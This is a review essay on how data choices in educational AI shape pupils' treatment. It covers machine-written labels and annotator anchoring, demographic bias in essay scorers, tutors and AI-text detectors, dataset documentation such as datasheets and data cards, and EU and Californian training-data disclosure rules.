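A simulated pupil responded several times under each condition, and a model scored each response 1 for full progress, 0.5 for partial progress or 0 for none. If the pupil averages 0.75 both after a hint and after a plain acknowledgement, the hint has a value of zero. By this measure, nearly half of the interventions brought no benefit or did harm.

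Pal and colleagues suspect that labels made with the answer in view encourage needless interruptions, because the annotator can always see something to fix. Tutors do interrupt too much, and in the researchers' simulated sessions a tutor trained to weigh the value of speaking solved more problems in fewer turns. But the "nearly half" figure depends on the simulated pupil. If the pupil drops its mistakes whatever the tutor says, as the seven models with misconceptions did, a precise hint will seem no more effective than a simple acknowledgement. The researchers say their results concern simulated tutoring and are not direct evidence of lasting learning in people. Until someone repeats the comparison with children, the figure is best taken as a result about this simulation only.

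### Do people correct the machine or follow it?

The usual safeguard is to have people check a model's labels. The chemistry tutoring study *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* did this more thoroughly than most. After its two experts had settled their own set of labels, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 230 further utterances. Two people independently reviewed every label and confirmed or replaced it. The researchers used the reviewed labels as the gold standard for testing Gemini's final instructions. Average kappas for the main groups of labels were between 0.79 and 0.84. Gemini then labelled all 1,260 sessions, which contained more than 20,000 student turns.

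The reviewers saw Gemini's answers before settling on their own. They had reason to take those answers seriously, since a model sometimes catches what a tired person misses, but seeing them first can inflate the model's measured accuracy. Suppose the reviewers would have independently chosen the model's label for 184 of the 230 utterances, or 80 percent. If they accept half of the model's other 46 labels as plausible, the gold standard will match the model on 207 utterances, or 90 percent. The model's measured accuracy will be ten percentage points higher than if they had labelled independently.

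Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested it by showing crowd workers a model's suggestions while they labelled texts on which several answers were defensible. The workers took the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels, and they were no faster than unassisted workers. When the researchers evaluated a model against the assisted labels, it appeared to perform better than it did against the unassisted ones. This is good evidence that people defer to a model's suggestions on subjective tasks. Experts who know the codebook well may resist more, but the chemistry study can't show whether its reviewers did.

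GeoDial shows how hard it is to tell whether teachers agree with a model's suggestion or defer to it. For each tutor turn, the teacher chose a strategy, and Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o then proposed wording to fit it. Teachers picked one of the proposals for about 77 percent of turns and used their own wording for 22.5 percent. They may have picked the proposals because they were usually good or because picking one was easier than typing. Either way, a tutor trained on these conversations would learn experienced teachers' strategies mostly in the models' words.

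A simple remedy is to have annotators give their own answers before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its writer, used this order. The researchers could still benefit from the model's answers afterwards. For instance, the model's answers included an inference the annotators had overlooked, that someone who complains in Italian that a dish doesn't look vegetarian is probably a vegetarian.

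Reviewing labels also does not change how they are defined. In the chemistry study, students who were stuck seldom recovered after the tutor checked their understanding. When this check was the tutor's first response, a correct answer came next in only 11 percent of cases. The study suggests that the codebook may be partly responsible, because a question like "Does that make sense?" invites a "yes", which can never count as a completely correct answer in chemistry. Reviewers who applied the codebook correctly could still have confirmed each of those labels.

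### The case for machine labels

Many researchers would reply that without machine labels, the data would realistically go unlabelled. *From Tool to Teammate* puts the cost of coding thousands of sessions at $5 to $8 per coding scheme, while people working by hand usually code tens or hundreds. Its model-based classifiers reached kappas of 0.91 to 0.93, and it suggests that one person using such classifiers could do work that normally needs several trained coders. A small team could then study questions that only a well-funded one could afford to study before.

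Models also make it easier to keep labels consistent. When a definition changes, a model can relabel everything overnight, whereas the educators behind Cornell's codebook left their earlier labels as they were. But consistency also spreads errors. If a model treats "he be working" as a mistake, it will probably do so in every essay, while a panel of people might include someone who objects. The *Consensus Trap* review criticises researchers for discarding such objections, and a single machine label records none.

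Adding a second model may not help much. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) examines models that check other models' labels for tutoring moves, as a cheaper alternative to having two people code everything. These checks can catch slips, but Sharma and colleagues cite research which found that language models depart from good teaching in similar ways because their pretraining is similar. If that is right, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku may have agreed on some ConvoLearn dialogues because they make the same mistakes, and their kappa would not reveal this.

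The privacy case for simulated pupils is strong because no child takes part. The case for labels written by models is weaker. Fewer people read real transcripts when a model labels them, but using a commercial model means sending children's words to another company. Researchers can avoid this by running a model on their own computers.

Labels written by models often get only a fairly light check. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) analyses more than 17,000 chatbot messages, and one person checked 10 percent of the model's labels, in a sample that sensibly included extra examples of rare labels. For two of the four sets of labels, this person agreed with the model more than the human coders had agreed with each other (0.85 against 0.74 in one case). The model may have followed the codebook more closely than people do, or the checker may have deferred to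 the labels already on the screen. For another set, agreement with the model was only 0.71, compared with 0.89 between people, so the check did expose a weakness in the model's labelling.

A better check need not take much more work. The makers of a dataset like ConvoLearn could have teachers score 200 dialogues before seeing any model's score, and leave those dialogues out when developing the model's instructions. If the teachers and the model agreed on 80 percent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. A random sample of 200 would include only about 18 dialogues on cultural responsiveness, so the makers would need to add more to find out whether the model scores them fairly.

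## What dataset choices do to a model's treatment of pupils

Choices about filters, rubrics and labels matter to pupils only if they change the marks, comments or hints they receive. Researchers have found many cases in which a model marks or addresses one group of pupils differently from another. They know much less about the causes, because most tests examine a finished model and few change only the training data.

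### Measuring a gap in marks

Human raters often give different groups of pupils different average marks, so a gap between groups in a machine's marks doesn't show that the machine added anything. To find out, researchers compare the machine's marks with the human marks within each group, using the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) / spread of the scores

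The spread is the square root of the average of the two sets' variances. If both sets have the same standard deviation, the spread equals that standard deviation. A negative SMD means the machine marks the group lower than people do. The table gives an invented example.

| | English learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Average machine score | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Standard deviation of both sets | 0.8 | 1.0 |
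| SMD | −0.25 | +0.10 |

Here the gap between the groups grows from 0.9 points to 1.2. A machine that copied the human scores perfectly would have an SMD of zero for both groups and leave the gap at 0.9, even if the raters had been unfair.

In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, Christopher Ormerod, who works for a testing company, reports SMDs for markers trained on PERSUADE 2.0. A marker that used only the essay's text had SMDs of −0.59 for English learners, −0.51 for pupils with an identified disability, −0.36 for economically disadvantaged pupils and +0.44 for Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. Guidelines that David Williamson and others published in 2012 treat any SMD beyond 0.10 in either direction as a warning. Ormerod calls the results higher than expected and says SMDs can be unreliable for small groups.

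The economically disadvantaged group is large, with 4,252 of the 10,402 test essays, but its figure is hard to reconcile with the marker's accuracy. About 67 percent of the marker's scores matched the human score exactly, and its overall average was almost right. If scores in this group have a standard deviation of about a point, and the marker was seldom wrong by more than a point, then in roughly nine-tenths of its disagreements with raters it would have to score poorer pupils lower than the raters did or other pupils higher. That would be remarkable for a program that receives only the text. The calculation may have compared each group with the average for all pupils, which would mix the gap in human scores into the result. Someone should recalculate these figures before schools rely on them.

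### Essay markers and pupils' backgrounds

A scoring model trained on human scores may learn whatever patterns those scores contain. In *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, Plasencia-Calaña (2025) tried to predict the human scores in PERSUADE 2.0 from pupils' demographic details alone, without the essays. The predictions barely agreed with the human scores on a topic about the electoral college (weighted kappa 0.02) but agreed closely on one about seeking several people's opinions (0.81). The corpus's own raters agreed with each other at only 0.745, so on the second topic a pupil's background predicted the score better than one rater usually predicts another. The essays from different groups may have come from different schools, where the quality of pupils' writing also differed. Prejudice among raters is unlikely to explain so close a match.

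Plasencia-Calaña then compared a marker trained on the human scores with GPT-4o-mini, which had only the rubric and its instructions. The measure, equalised odds, compares how often a system correctly or wrongly gives each score to each group. On the topic about opinions, the disparity between boys and girls at a score of 4 was 0.58 for the trained marker and 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini. Between white pupils and all others, the trained marker's disparity at a score of 5 was 0.91.

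On other topics neither system was consistently better, and some of the largest gaps were at very high or low scores, which few essays receive. The results are consistent with the trained marker having learned a pattern from its training scores, but they don't prove it, because Plasencia-Calaña did not retrain the marker on different scores.

Yang and colleagues asked whether a model can infer a writer's traits from an essay and whether this affects the mark. In two separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender and whether English was their first language, or answered "uncertain". It scored the essay in a third session. It guessed gender for only about 8 percent of essays and was usually right when it did. It guessed language background for almost all of them, with an average accuracy of 82 percent.

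Most of the writers were native speakers, and on five of the six topics GPT-4o would have been right more often by always answering "native". It did better than that only on distance learning, the topic with by far the most non-native writers, where it was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for always answering "native".

When GPT-4o had correctly predicted the writer's first language, its scoring errors were about 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When its prediction was wrong or uncertain, the difference almost disappeared. Gender made little difference. The essays it correctly identified as non-native probably had the most noticeable signs of a second language, and those signs could affect the mark directly, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o marks writers less accurately because it has identified them as non-native. The pattern was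 statistically significant on three topics, reversed on a fourth and unclear on the other two.

### Feedback that changes with the pupil's description

Researchers can separate the effect of the writing from the effect of knowing about the writer by keeping the essay the same and changing only what they tell the model about the student. Tan, Phalen and Demszky did this in *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) with 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE and four models from OpenAI and Meta. They asked the models for comments that would "best address the student's needs", then either added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has an English language learner designation", or added nothing.

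The comments changed in ways that match familiar stereotypes. When told that the writer was an English learner, the models commented more on spelling, verbs and vocabulary and less on evidence and reasoning, although the essay contained the same errors. Feedback to pupils described as Hispanic also focused on correct English. One comment told a pupil described as Black that community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Another told a pupil described as Asian to capitalise "I" to show "self-respect and attention to detail". Pupils described as White got more comments on argument and evidence.

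Tan and colleagues identified the 20 words most typical of each kind of feedback and measured how often they appeared. Naming a pupil as an English learner raised the share of words typical of feedback for that group from 4.9 percent to 8.7 percent. For pupils described as Black, the share rose from 1.0 percent to 2.9 percent. Part of each increase comes from the method, because the researchers chose words that were more common in the same feedback. The word lists and examples are better evidence that the content changed than the percentages are of the size of the change. Names typical of a group, without any stated identity, had smaller and less consistent effects.

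Being Hispanic is not a learning need, and these changes give a pupil whose English is already good rules about capital letters instead of comments on the argument. A teacher might defend some of the changes for English learners, who may want more help with grammar. Tan and colleagues note that research on human teachers has found similar habits, including extra praise and less criticism for minority pupils. They didn't test whether pupils learned less from the altered comments, and the models they studied are now old.

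A second study, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), also used 600 real essays and changed either the gendered words in the essay or the stated gender of its author. In every model, the feedback changed more when male terms became female than when female terms became male. Stating the author's gender affected only the GPT and Llama models. The study measured the distance between numerical representations of two pieces of feedback, which shows that they differ but not which is better.

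The two studies partly conflict about the feedback girls receive. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* describes feedback as more controlling under female cues and more supportive of the pupil's own choices under male cues. Tan and colleagues found that feedback to girls contained more hedged suggestions using "consider" and "may", wording they interpret elsewhere in the study as leaving pupils a choice. Both studies show that gender cues change the feedback, but a developer could not tell from these results which way to correct it.

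### Tutors told about a pupil's background

*EduFair-Bench* (September 2026) extends this kind of test from single comments to whole conversations. It gave five AI tutors 907 maths questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry, though GPT-5-mini got only 30 percent of the questions to save money. In the main test, it told the tutor one fact about the pupil's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. The same model, with the same instructions, played the pupil every time and was not told this fact. Another model judged whether the tutor found the mistake, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, gave the pupil something to do next and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

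For each question, the researchers compared two conversations that differed in the stated fact. They ranked the differences in quality by size and calculated

r = (sum of ranks favouring group A − sum of ranks favouring group B) / sum of both

An r of 0.10, the study's threshold for a meaningful effect, corresponds to a split of 55 to 45. First language and immigration background had larger effects than gender or income. The largest effect was for first language in physics with DeepSeek-R1-70B, where the average size of r across the five measures was 0.28, or a split of about 64 to 36. In maths, the pupil's stated background mostly affected how tutors broke down a problem and what they told the pupil to do next. In physics and chemistry, it mostly affected the tone of corrections.

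These averages probably exaggerate the gaps. The researchers ignored the sign of r before averaging, so random differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. If a measure differs between the two conversations on only 50 questions, chance alone produces an average of about 0.12. A tutor's tone can be judged only when the pupil has made a mistake, which further reduces the number of usable questions. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for individual comparisons, but their main results rely on the averages. Without the sign, the averages also don't show whether immigrant pupils got better or worse tutoring than others.

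The result also depends on whether the tutor is given the pupil's background directly or only a name that suggests it. Llama-3.1-8B was the most consistent of the five when the researchers stated the background. When they gave it only a name that suggested both gender and ethnicity, its average gap reached 0.21, higher than any figure for GPT-5-mini in the same test. A school that removed the background details from a pupil's profile but left the name could still get uneven tutoring.

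### Detectors of AI writing

Programs that claim to detect AI-written text were an early and widely reported example of unequal treatment. In 2023, Weixin Liang and others found that such detectors labelled as AI-written more than half of a set of essays by learners of English for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Many detectors treat predictable wording (low perplexity) as a sign of machine writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

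Later tests mostly confirm that a gap exists but suggest that its size depends on the detector. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four freely available detectors on about 8,000 American pupils' essays, half of them by English learners. They report recall, which they treat as a guide to how often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI-generated. All four detectors had lower recall for English learners, but by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The most accurate detector's recall was 77 percent for English learners and 85 percent for others. The exact error rates are uncertain because Basu and colleagues say they used only human-written texts for this evaluation, but their precision figures vary in a way that would be impossible if they had.

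All four detectors also had lower recall on tweets in African American Language (AAL) than on tweets in standard English. But on the school essays, the most accurate detector had almost the same recall for Black pupils (87 percent) as for white pupils (86 percent). This suggests that features of the writing affect recall more than the writer's race does.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and others in which sixteen systems again labelled English learners' essays as AI-written more often. It also suggests that writing conditions may account for some of the gap. Exams encourage a regimented style that resembles machine text, and English learners write many of their essays for exams. Liang's study compared TOEFL essays with essays that American eighth-graders wrote for a different task. If writing conditions explain part of the gap, adding more learners' essays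 to a detector's training data would help less than adding more exam essays by all kinds of writers.

### Where the gaps come from

Any of these gaps could arise from the pretraining text, the labels, later training or the prompt. The effect of the prompt is the easiest to demonstrate. Tan and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt and the comments on the same 600 essays shifted, so the sentence caused the shift. But a model can associate "Hispanic" with poor English only because of something in its training, and the experiment doesn't identify what.

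In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained scoring models based on BERT, a small language model, to give 0, 1 or 2 to eighth-graders' short answers in California's science test. They varied only the training data, using four sets of equal size for each question: answers by English learners only, by other pupils only, by both in equal numbers, and by both in their natural proportions. The table shows the median results for six questions with about 30,000 answers by English learners and ten questions with about 200. The score gap is other pupils' average score minus English learners' average score.

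| Source of the scores | Accuracy, about 30,000 | Score gap, about 30,000 | Accuracy, about 200 | Score gap, about 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 0.54 | – | 0.49 |
| Trained on natural proportions | 93% | 0.54 | 76% | 0.47 |
| Trained on equal numbers | 93% | 0.54 | 76% | 0.37 |
| Trained on English learners only | 92% | 0.52 | 54% | 0.14 |
| Trained on other pupils only | 93% | 0.55 | 74% | 0.43 |

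The mix of pupils mattered a great deal when there was little data and hardly at all when there was plenty, so this experiment does show a link between a choice about data and the marks that groups receive. However, a smaller gap between groups doesn't necessarily mean fairer marking. The marker trained on 200 answers by English learners had a gap of only 0.14, but it was wrong almost half the time. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as it would be if it gave everyone the same score. Training on equal numbers from each group is more interesting because it reduced the gap without losing accuracy.

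Guo and colleagues conclude that their findings should ease unnecessary fears of AI bias. Their evidence is strongest for the questions with 30,000 answers by English learners, far more than most schools or companies could collect. They also found no distortion on five questions with about 1,000 such answers, but their statistical test on so few questions could not have reached significance, however large the differences. They treated human scores as correct throughout. If raters had marked down good science because of poor English, the best automated markers in the table would have reproduced the error.

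None of these studies changes the labels while keeping the essays the same. Plasencia-Calaña's results make it likely that patterns in human scores pass into a trained marker, but this is still an inference. A direct test would train two identical markers on the same essays, one with scores from raters who know AAL well and one with scores from raters who do not, then compare their marks on new essays in AAL.

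*EduFair-Bench* tests both Qwen2.5-7B and TutorRL-7B, a tutor that other researchers made by training Qwen2.5-7B further with reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for better replies. After this training, the average gap associated with a pupil's first language was larger in all three subjects, rising from 0.07 to 0.14 in maths. The gap in the tone of corrections in physics fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Since the two tutors share their pretraining, the extra training is the likely source of any real change. However, the averages are noisy, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the training examples from that of the reward.

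Two experiments suggest that pretraining plays a role. The comparison of models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu showed that an educational filter makes a model worse at predicting tweets in AAL. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between models and then measured their cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. Models with the same pretraining still had similar biases, whichever instruction data they were fine-tuned on. Neither experiment involved teaching, and cognitive biases may behave differently from stereotypes about pupils.

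Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, make a bolder claim about pretraining in education. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of the NCTE maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching, such as managing behaviour and dealing with pupils' mistakes. They compared these ratings with trained experts' ratings and with value-added measures, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results predicted.

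The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were no better at identifying the teachers whose pupils learned most, and some were worse. Keeping only the ratings on which several models all agreed often made the match with pupils' learning even worse. These results are relevant to developers who use models to label lessons or score tutors, but they do not show that the same models teach badly.

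Hardy and Kim estimate that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15 percent of the variation in error. They suggest that shared pretraining explains much of the rest, partly because real lessons are almost absent from the web. This is plausible, but the study did not vary pretraining. In their breakdown, only about a fifth of the variation doesn't involve the choice of model, and much of the remainder depends on how a particular model responds to a particular transcript. Hardy and Kim reply that models tend to err in the same direction even when the size of the error differs.

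The models could lean in the same direction for other reasons, however. The experts watched videos, while the models received only transcripts, so they all lacked the same information about what happened in the room. Developers also fine-tune their models in similar ways, often to please the people who rate the models' answers.

The field still lacks an experiment that traces a single change in pretraining data through to the help pupils receive. Researchers could pretrain two models on collections that differ only in how much African American Language (AAL) they contain, fine-tune both on the same tutoring data, and compare the hints the models give to pupils who write in AAL. Pretraining even a fairly small model is expensive, which probably explains why researchers usually start from models that companies have already trained.

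### Is it enough to measure gaps?

Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* that a system can perform equally well for all groups and still reproduce injustice, because schools already treat groups unequally and the system serves the schools' purposes. One of their examples is software that detects whether pupils are bored or frustrated and tries to move them into a more productive state. Even if it were equally accurate for Black and white pupils, one could still object that schools shouldn't manage children's emotions this way, especially schools that already discipline Black pupils more often.

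Madaio and colleagues find the same problem in the history of testing. Older American admissions tests included questions that assumed knowledge of polo and regattas. Test makers responded by checking whether questions were equally hard for pupils from different groups who had the same estimated ability. Madaio and colleagues argue that this approach pushed aside the question of how ability had been defined.

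The SMD has a similar limitation, because it doesn't detect any prejudice that a marker has copied from the raters. Madaio and colleagues also cite Alexandra Chouldechova's proof that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once when groups differ in their underlying rates. Somebody therefore has to choose between them on grounds other than statistics.

Researchers who measure gaps can reply that without measurement nobody can show that harm is happening or check whether a remedy has worked. A pupil who gets a comment about capital letters can't tell that a classmate with the same essay would have got one about evidence. *EduFair-Bench* therefore calls an audit before classroom use an ethical prerequisite. Hardy and Kim similarly argue that when measures are noisy, researchers should use methods that can cope with the noise instead of giving up on measurement.

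Developers could do more to test for bias. Eynon notes in *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education* that very few machine learning studies in education meaningfully use demographic data to do so, and that very few products mention such checks in their online advertising. Madaio and colleagues also rely on measurement, citing figures showing that Black children in the United States are more than twice as likely as white children to attend high-poverty schools, and studies showing that software rates messages in African American Language as more toxic.

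The reply defends measurement convincingly but doesn't justify stopping at comparisons with human scores. Some of the critics' concerns call for different measurements. Hardy and Kim checked models' ratings against pupils' learning as well as expert opinion, and researchers could do the same for feedback by testing which comments help pupils improve. Even then, the results depend on the categories in the data. Eynon points out that rates of dyslexia diagnosis vary with pupils' social background, so comparing pupils with and without a recorded diagnosis will put some dyslexic children in the wrong group.

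Such tests can't address other concerns. Even if an audit shows that a boredom detector works equally well for every group, parents and teachers may still decide they don't want one in the classroom.

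## What dataset documentation records and whether it works

Outsiders could test how FineWeb-Edu treats style and dialect because Hugging Face published the files behind it. But tutoring transcripts alone don't show how many families refused to take part, or which chats the makers discarded and why. Someone has to record that information, preferably before the people who know it move to other jobs.

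### Four formats

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Their template has about fifty questions, covering why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who will maintain it. The makers answer in prose. Gebru and colleagues didn't want software to write the answers, because they hoped the work would "encourage reflection on the process of creating, distributing, and maintaining a dataset" (quoted in Ciston, *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, 2025).

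Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, a format for documenting language data, in the same year. A data statement identifies the variety of language, so "English" is not specific enough if the speakers use African American Language (AAL) or Indian English. It also describes the speakers, the annotators and the situation, such as whether people were talking or typing, and to whom. This helps readers spot mismatches, such as when none of the people judging the grammar of AAL speakers speak AAL.

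The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues also introduced in 2018, imitates the nutrition panel on a food packet. Software calculates much of it from the data, such as how many values are missing and which columns correlate. The label could show that essays by English learners have lower scores, but somebody would still have to explain why. Data cards, which Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google described in 2022, arrange information about a dataset in layers of increasing detail. A manager can learn from one line whether a dataset contains personal information, and an engineer can read further to learn how the makers removed it.

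In practice the formats overlap. Hugging Face calls the page that accompanies a dataset a "dataset card", and makers can put any of this material in it.

### What critical scholars would add

Critical scholars want documentation to cover the decisions behind a dataset as well as its contents. The datasheet template partly does this, as it includes questions about who funded the dataset, what crowd workers earned and whether people who consented can withdraw their consent. It has no question about which options the makers rejected or how people can challenge the categories.

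A finished dataset may not show which options its makers rejected. A datasheet for PERSUADE 2.0 could describe all seven of its labels accurately, and a reader unfamiliar with Toulmin's model of argument would not suspect that there was no label for the warrant.

Milagros Miceli did the fieldwork at labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Miceli and other colleagues have since argued that annotators should help write the documentation, including an account of how the instructions reached them. Annotators may know things that the dataset's makers don't. Paullada and colleagues describe how the artist Everest Pipkin spent hundreds of hours watching an entire video dataset. Pipkin suggested that people paid to label such collections may know the contents better than the curators do.

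More questions take more work to answer, though, and a company could respond to "who benefits?" with only a vague statement of good intentions. A question is worth including if some possible answer would change what a reader does.

### A datasheet for tutoring transcripts

Suppose a tutoring company in Ireland releases 2,000 typed chats about fractions. The company, the chats and all the figures in the table are fictional.

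| Question | Answer | Decision it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Which country and curriculum do the chats follow? | Ireland, fifth and sixth class, 2024–25 | A developer elsewhere checks the vocabulary and order of topics before fine-tuning a tutor on them. |
| Who commissioned the data, and why? | The company, to train a tutor that gives hints | A school doesn't accept the company's labels as the test for comparing its tutor with a rival's. |
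| How old are the pupils, and what do they speak at home? | 412 pupils aged 10 to 13; 66 speak a language other than English. The company stores this apart from the chats. | An auditor asks the company to test for differences by home language, knowing that only large ones would show up. |
| Who consented? | Parents, for research on tutoring only; 38 percent of those the company asked said yes | A developer of software that monitors behaviour has to find other data. |
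| Who wrote the codebook, and what did they reject? | Two researchers and a teacher. They considered counting a worked solution as good help for beginners and decided against it. | A developer who wants a tutor to use worked solutions relabels those turns. |
| Who applied the labels? | Six annotators, two of them former primary teachers, at €16 an hour | A developer trusts the labels for arithmetic errors but asks more teachers to recheck "confusing for the pupil". |
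| What happened when annotators disagreed? | Three people labelled each turn. The main file gives the majority's label and a second file gives all three. | A developer trains on the split votes instead of the majority's label. |
| What did filtering remove? | 900 of 2,900 chats, all with fewer than ten messages | A developer asks for the short chats before training a tutor to respond to pupils who give up. |
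| Who or what changed the wording? | Software replaced names. Nobody corrected spelling or grammar. | A developer can use the chats to train a model to read pupils' own typing. |
| Which uses are unsuitable? | Grading pupils, rating tutors and teaching other subjects | A school refuses a grading tool whose maker trained it on these chats. |
| Who can object, and what happens then? | A parent can withdraw a chat at any time. The company issues a new version within 30 days. | A developer records which version it used and plans for retraining. |

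A company would probably be most tempted to be vague about filtering and rejected options, because these details can reveal a weakness. Some dataset makers volunteer them anyway. Zent and colleagues, for example, reported which Eedi chats they had removed.

A complete datasheet can also describe a poor dataset. Even if all six annotators in the example had misread the codebook, every answer in the table would still be true.

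### How complete documentation is and who reads it

Published documentation often gives little detail about the decisions that required judgement. Scheuerman and others, cited by Paullada and colleagues, reviewed face datasets and found that the makers commonly failed to specify how annotators had assigned race and gender. Geiger and others found similar gaps in research papers that used Twitter data.

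Many developers publish no documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis by Weixin Liang and others of 32,111 model cards, the equivalent documents for models, on Hugging Face. Only 44.2 percent of models had one. In 2024 Xinyu Yang and others examined 7,433 dataset cards on the same site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent of the cards had text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9 percent for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for use, where makers would warn about bias, had the least text.

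A correlation between good documentation and popularity doesn't prove that documentation attracts users, since well-funded teams probably produce both better data and better cards. Liang and others added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. This is somewhat better evidence that people look at cards, but it doesn't show whether anyone decides against using a model after reading its card.

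Karen Boyd (not danah boyd) tested whether engineers read datasheets. In a 2021 study, 23 engineers thought aloud while using a deliberately problematic dataset, and 11 of them also had a datasheet. Those 11 opened it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and engineers may read more carefully when they know someone is listening than they would before a deadline.

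Writing a datasheet seems to have less effect on the writer than Gebru and colleagues hoped. Amy Heger and others interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who answered questions from the template about their own data. The practitioners didn't connect the questions with responsible AI and wanted to automate as much of the work as possible. A later reader could still learn from their answers. None of these studies involved educational data or followed a dataset into a finished product, so the effect on pupils is unknown.

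### A million library books

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) documents, with unusual care, a much larger collection of books that Harvard Library began digitising with Google in 2006. The team has released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes, about 242 billion tokens, for training and studying language models.

The team's report includes facts that many dataset makers would leave out. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes, but the team could retrieve only 1,004,977. The team says it doesn't fully know what happened to the other 70,922, but guesses that at least some were never scanned.

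The text comes from software that reads scanned pages and makes mistakes with old print. Cargnelutti and colleagues cleaned it where they could but also released the original output, so users can undo the cleaning. If the makers of tutoring transcripts did the same, researchers could recover dialect features that a grammar correction had removed. The Harvard team also added the prefix "gen" to fields its own software produced, such as a book's likely topic, so users are less likely to mistake a generated label for a librarian's catalogue entry.

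The report is detailed enough for readers to refine one of its claims. Cargnelutti and colleagues say that 60 percent of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920, but about 32 percent of the volumes, including periodicals, had no date they could use. Among volumes with a usable date, the share is 89 percent. Text this old might suit a history tutor, but the developer of a biology tutor should expect almost all of it to predate discoveries such as penicillin. The team also warns users about racist and colonial language.

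Anyone can use the catalogue information. To get the text, users must accept a noncommercial licence and give contact details, and the team has held back the scanned images for now. It calls this "minor friction" that can help build a community around the data.

Classroom datasets are harder to document than Harvard's books. Librarians had catalogued the books long before anyone wanted to train a model on them, and most of the authors are dead. A tutoring company has no catalogue to start from, must protect living children, and usually has fewer staff. Still, the fictional datasheet above would take days rather than months to write if someone had kept notes.

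### What the law requires companies to disclose

Datasheets are voluntary. Two recent laws, one European and one Californian, require disclosure from the companies whose models most AI tutors use.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to fill in a six-page template covering the model, its data sources and some of the processing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must also disclose whether they trained on people's interactions with their products, which could include pupils' chats. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027.

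California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including whether the training data contains personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and why the developer cleaned it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

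| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets by name, crawlers and collection dates, and the top 10 percent of scraped domains (for small companies, the top 5 percent or 1,000, whichever is lower) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary |
| Labels | No section on them | Types of label, if the data has any |
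| Fine-tuning another company's model | Covered only if the change makes the company the provider of a new general-purpose model; the summary then covers only the added data | Covered if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs |
| Penalties | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own, but the state can probably use its Unfair Competition Law |

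The row on fine-tuning matters most for education. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company that fine-tunes a tutor on classroom transcripts would almost never reach that threshold, so its European customers could read about the web text behind the original model but not about the transcripts. The Californian law probably does cover such a tutor, but neither law requires a company to disclose who wrote the rubric, whether the annotators had taught, or what happened when they disagreed.

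### How much companies have published

European disclosure began slowly. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found five summaries. In March, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count from five days later. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, includes two of the researchers who made the January search. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thought should have one but didn't. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines helped.

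The lab also grades each summary for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and usefulness (whether someone could find it, understand it and act on it). One summary from Pleias, a small French company, got an A+ for both, and Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 got a B+ for both. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Every summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta that the lab has graded got a D+ for usefulness. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 got a D+ or lower.

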